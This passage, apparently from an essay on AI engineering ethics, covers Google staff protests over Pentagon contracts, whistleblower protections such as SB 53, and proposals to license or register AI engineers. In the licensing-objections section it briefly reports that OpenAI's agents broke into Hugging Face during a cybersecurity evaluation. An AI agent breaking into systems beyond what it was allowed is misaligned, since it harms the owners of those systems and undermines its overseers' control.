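Turner also got little help from the pledge's signatories outside Google. He asked two of them, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, to speak out in February. On a conference stage in Paris, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would probably poll its members on a statement. By Turner's account, the association neither held the poll nor issued a statement, and Bengio's office declined to make a statement. Neither man had broken the pledge, which commits signatories to stay out of weapons work but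 not to defend others who refuse it.

### Resignations and a company's refusal

Some employees did leave. Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, resigned in June 2026. Mayrhofer said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, TechRadar). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in October over what he considered inadequate oversight of military uses. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

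These people gave up good jobs over a principle, and at least some of them might have stayed if Google had refused to sign. But they left one by one over several months, after the company had signed. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a current DeepMind employee said Google could fill such vacancies with people at the start of their careers. None of the 2026 letters committed signers to leave on a particular date, or once enough colleagues had agreed to go. Such a commitment would have made the threat more credible, but it would also have required much more of each person and probably attracted fewer signatures.

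Dean left in August with colleagues to found a start-up, although Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them. Turner welcomed Dean's decision as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon contract. The departure is therefore weak evidence about whether pledges work, since Dean may have left only because a start-up appealed to him more.

Anthropic's refusal was more effective than any of these resignations. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its contract limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and threatened to treat it as a security risk if it didn't. Anthropic kept the limits. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and the company sued. According to Turner, a judge later called the security-risk designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

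This was a decision by the company, not a pledge by its engineers. An Anthropic engineer who opposed autonomous weapons did not have to confront a manager or resign, because the leadership had already refused. The weakness is that engineers in this position depend on their leaders. Google's leaders also ruled out weapons work in 2018 but changed their minds seven years later.

### The right to warn

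Most of the Google protesters wanted to object without leaving. A licensed engineer can do that by refusing to approve an unsafe design, but an AI engineer usually has to rely on persuasion or publicity. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking AI companies to make such dissent safer. OpenAI had recently faced criticism for exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested equity if they disparaged the company.

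The letter asked companies to make four commitments. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away money they had already earned. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

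California turned part of this into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, keep whoever files a report informed, and brief senior officers and directors.

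SB 53 therefore covers much of the request for anonymous reporting, though not the independent body. It only partly meets the request about gagging agreements, because companies can't use them to block reports to the authorities but may still use them against someone who talks to a newspaper. It doesn't protect employees who go public, even if they reveal nothing confidential.

SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who build the models. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Act would not help a Google engineer who objects to a lawful military use of Gemini, even if that use could kill more than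 50 people.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and it was still in committee at the end of that year. As introduced, it would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. They could report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company, but would not be protected if they went straight to the press. Their employer could not make them sign these rights away.

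In Britain, where DeepMind is based, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already cancels contract terms that stop workers from making legally protected disclosures, for example about crimes or dangers to health. The Act would often not cover a moral objection to a lawful contract. Liguori spoke to the BBC in October despite a clause that she said barred her from criticising Google for life.

Other staff then challenged the clause, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). That same week an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company, as Breese reported. This is close to the first thing the 2024 letter asked for, and employees got it through public pressure. But Google gave up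 far less than it would have by cancelling a Pentagon contract, and a promise not to enforce a clause is easier to reverse than a change in the law.

Google's UK staff also gained a more formal way to organise in November, when the trade union Prospect secured the right to speak to them, days after new rules on workplace access took effect (Law360, *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*). Prospect can use this access to recruit members, but the access does not oblige Google to negotiate with the union about military contracts.

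## The case that only licensing or outside enforcement can bind engineers

Google's employees could not stop the Pentagon contract because they had no authority over it. Sceptics of codes and pledges conclude that engineers will keep a commitment under pressure only if someone outside the company can punish them for breaking it, or support them when they refuse an order. They usually compare engineers with doctors, who can lose the right to practise if they ignore medical ethics. Hospital managers know this when they give doctors instructions.

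By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles closely resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

### What doctors have and AI engineers lack

Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put their patients' interests before their own. An engineer who builds a model to screen insurance claims works for the insurer. The person whose claim the model rejects isn't the engineer's client and wants the opposite of what the insurer wants. Hospitals have to watch their budgets too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting money ahead of patients'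 health.

Medicine also has a long professional history, and it rewrote its rules after grave abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A doctor who recruits patients for a trial inherits those lessons, but an engineer who assembles training data has no comparable tradition to draw on and may work with physicists, statisticians and web developers who learned different habits. The engineer may also never hear about the people whose claims the model wrongly rejected, while doctors often see how their patients fare.

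Doctors have proven ways to turn principles into practice. If a confused patient needs surgery, the doctor can follow hospital policy on consent, look at earlier cases or ask an ethics committee. An engineer told to make an insurance model "fair" must first choose a definition of fairness. The model could reject the same share of claims from every ethnic group, or make the same rate of mistakes about each group, but often it can't do both. As of 2019, most tests of methods for building values into software had taken place in universities. The IEEE 7000 standard has since set out a detailed process for companies, but they don't have to use it.

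Finally, doctors are legally accountable. A patient can sue a negligent doctor and complain to a board that can take away the doctor's licence. The rejected claimant may have a case against the insurer, but can't report the engineer to anyone with similar power, since ACM and IEEE can at most expel a member.

The evidence is strongest on accountability. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This fits the disappointing results of the experiment on the ACM Code. But employers can enforce codes too, so the finding supports enforcement in general more than licensing in particular.

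Mittelstadt proposes five remedies. Groups that publish principles should explain how these will affect real products, and accept binding accountability and independent audits. Companies should let researchers study their products, so that professional standards can develop from real cases. Governments may need to license developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. Ethicists should examine companies and business models as well as individual engineers. Developers should also treat ethics as an ongoing debate, because technical fixes can't settle moral disagreements. His point about companies is a reason for caution about licensing, because licensing boards could punish engineers for choices their employers forced on them.

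### Ethics washing

Some critics go further and accuse companies of ethics washing, which means adopting ethical principles to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing their conduct. Mittelstadt considers a similar charge of "virtue signalling" hard to dismiss. A developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, but signing can improve the developer's reputation immediately and give politicians a reason not to legislate.

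The best reply is that even an insincere principle gives critics a standard to hold a company to. When Google removed its promise on weapons, for example, employees and journalists could point to the exact words it had deleted. In the United States, a specific promise to consumers can even have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat breaking it as deception.

This reply works only for promises specific enough that critics can show they were broken. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a company had failed to respect "human dignity". Critics also need to know what the company is doing, which is difficult when the work is classified or confidential.

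### Sharma's licence

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would rely on a licensing law instead of public embarrassment. Under this proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would be exempt, much as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory does not need a medical licence.

A federal licensing board would set the qualifications and decide which jobs count as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but would let the board decide whether compiling the data or testing the model does too. The board would include members of the public, and practising engineers would not be a majority.

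The board and professional associations would write the standards, which Sharma wants to be much more detailed than the ACM Code. Her model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. For that manual, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria and responding to public comments. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) suggests that an AI standard might require steps such as checking training data for bias and privacy violations.

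Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who skipped such a check. The board would investigate, hold a formal hearing in serious cases and allow appeals. It could reprimand or fine the engineer, order more training, restrict the engineer to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence. People harmed by a product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and courts would apply the profession's own standard of care.

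Large teams make it hard to say who was responsible for a mistake. Sharma draws an answer from the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer argued that each person on the project was responsible only for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee ruled that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it. Under the same rule, whoever approved an AI product would be responsible for everything from its data to its safety tests.

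In October 2026 Sharma said that a profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign" (Gosier 2026, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*). But a licence protects an engineer who refuses an order only if the order breaks a professional standard. Engineers disagreed about whether Google should work with the military at all, so the profession would first have had to forbid that work, as the American Medical Association forbids doctors to assist in torture.

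A state can overrule even a licensing board. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so.

### An untested medical model

A licence would help more in an ordinary dispute about safety. Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. A later review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use.

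Suppose an engineer at a start-up has trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It does well on scans from the two hospitals that supplied the training data, but nobody has tested it on scans from anywhere else. A customer wants the product on Monday, and a manager tells the engineer to release it.

Without a licence, the engineer can cite the ACM Code in objecting to the release, but the manager can reply that the company never agreed to follow it and give the job to a colleague. Resigning would not stop the release. If the engineer complies and the model misses cases of pneumonia, patients may sue the hospital or the start-up, but the engineer can still take a similar job elsewhere.

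Now suppose that a licensed engineer must approve every release, and that the profession requires a test on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The engineer can refuse to sign and show the manager the rule. Any licensed colleague who signed instead would run the same risk of losing their career. The manager could still fire the engineer, but the company couldn't sell the product without a licensed engineer's signature, so running the test would probably be its cheapest option.

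The licence works in this case because the standard specifies the missing test. If the standard required only "adequate" testing, the manager could look for a licensed engineer with lower standards. A product regulator could also require the test directly, and American law already treats much diagnostic software as a medical device. Licensing engineers would therefore add most in fields where no regulator checks the product.

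### Earlier attempts to license software engineers

*A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* recounts that Texas made software engineering a licensed discipline in June 1998, hoping to improve education and practice. The state's licensing board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society for help with its exams. ACM's Council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing, which it called premature and unlikely to solve software quality problems. In June 2000, ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

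ACM objected to the licence partly because software engineers would have had to qualify as Professional Engineers, which meant passing exams on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. ACM also thought a licence would assure the public that its holder could build reliable software, when software engineers did not yet know enough to promise that.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on safety-critical software, pointed out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company, so licensing would have missed almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. Examiners typically took three years to update a test. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could measure skill in building safe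 systems.

Some computer scientists disagreed. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, Parnas (2002) pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in safety-critical products, and argued that the reasons for licensing other engineers therefore applied to software developers.

The United States introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013. By early 2018 it had attracted only 81 candidates over five sittings, and NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, decided to discontinue it after April 2019. IEEE-USA, the institute's American branch, said one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many competent software engineers lacked the background.

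Low turnout is weak evidence against a compulsory licence, since most software engineers could work without passing the exam. The exemption for company employees matters more because, unless Congress overrode it, a licence on the same model would exclude nearly every engineer at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Objections to an AI licence

Knight and Leveson asked whether a licence should cover everyone who writes requirements, designs, codes, tests or manages software, or even someone who uses a spreadsheet. The boundary is harder to draw now that people with no training can ask an AI agent to write a program. Sharma would let the licensing board adjust the definition over time, as medicine has let nurse practitioners take over some of doctors' work. But the board would still need a definition clear enough for people to know when they were breaking the law.

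Licensing only the people who approve releases would be simpler. Many people may help design a bridge, but only the engineer who authorises the plans for submission to the state needs a licence. Sharma's Hyatt Regency example fits this narrower rule well.

The exemption for research creates another gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Gosier lists the incident among the alarms since Sharma's article. The agents were not serving customers, so a licence for commercial products might not have covered the engineers responsible.

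Standards could also go out of date. Sharma replies that experts can revise their own rules faster than a government can, and that other professions began with crude rules against the worst practices. This is a good answer for basic requirements, such as testing a medical model on new patients, but it is less convincing for the detailed manual she wants, because six years is a long time in AI.

Knight and Leveson worried that malpractice suits would let jurors and insurers, who are not engineers, decide what counts as good engineering. Sharma answers that courts would have to defer to expert evidence about the profession's customs, which would protect careful engineers. She acknowledges that insurers gained too much influence over medical standards and wants the government to prevent the same thing in AI.

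Companies might also move work to countries that require no licence. Sharma told Gosier that American laboratories won't slow down unless competitors abroad agree to do the same, because China is producing comparably powerful models. She was discussing a general slowdown, but laboratories would resist a costly licence for the same reason. A country could require a licensed engineer to approve every AI product sold there, wherever it was made. That would reduce the incentive to move work abroad, though people could still download foreign models.

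A profession can also use licensing to protect itself. Almost a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma concedes that licensing boards sometimes keep out competitors and go easy on their own members. Her remedies include public board members, better funding, open disciplinary proceedings and enforcement by a separate agency such as the FTC. Separate enforcement would be closer to the Dutch system, in which an independent body disciplines bankers. These safeguards are sensible, but they give more power to the government, which Sharma considers too slow and too easily influenced by industry to control AI alone.

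### Registration in Britain

BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, proposes something between a voluntary code and a licence. It keeps a public register of technologists who have met its professional criteria and are bound by its code of conduct. BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommends requiring registration for every public-sector technology job, including contractors' jobs. It emphasises high-impact roles, such as building systems that decide who can use essential services.

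As an employer and customer, the government could require engineers to be registered without banning unregistered people from building AI. A firm that wanted to sell software to a public hospital would need registered staff, so an engineer who lost registration would lose some work. The requirement would have much less effect on a company that sold only to private customers.

In its policy recommendations on AI, BCS calls for AI practitioners to be required to register, ideally with Chartered status. Its deputy president said in September 2026 that the industry needed to "professionalise" to give the public confidence that AI was safe (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

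In a YouGov poll of 2,202 adults that BCS commissioned in August 2025, 82% agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should have Chartered or registered status. But the poll measured what would make people trust technologists, not whether registration makes technologists behave better. BCS also has an interest in the result, since it runs a register that the government would make compulsory for many jobs.

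### Outside powers that need no individual licence

Research funders can enforce rules by threatening to withdraw funding. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on safety precautions. The precautions were voluntary until 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. Universities had to set up biosafety committees and could lose grants for breaking the rules. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many followed them voluntarily. That gap would be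 much larger in AI, where private companies pay for the most powerful models.

Conferences have power over researchers who need to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required papers in 2020 to discuss their impact on society, including possible harms. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review, and the organisers could reject it on ethical grounds, though not for a poor impact statement alone. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from that year's papers, concluded that researchers needed clearer guidance and better incentives. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist but kept the ethics review. The requirement made many researchers write about harms they might otherwise have ignored, but there is little evidence that it changed what they chose to study. Most wrote their statements after finishing the work. An AI company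 can avoid the review by releasing a model without submitting a paper.

China requires institutions to review the ethics of sensitive AI research, and the state enforces the requirement. A government expert committee published ethical norms for AI in 2021, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and human control. Binding measures on ethics review in science and technology took effect in December 2023. Under these measures, universities, research institutes and companies must set up an ethics committee if their AI research involves sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must conduct a second review of some projects, including systems that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry published more detailed draft measures for AI. Unlike the ACM Code, the 2023 measures apply whether or not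 an engineer or employer has agreed to them. But the engineer's own institution usually conducts the first review, and the government limits what a committee can question, so a Chinese engineer who objected to building a state surveillance system could not expect the committee's support.
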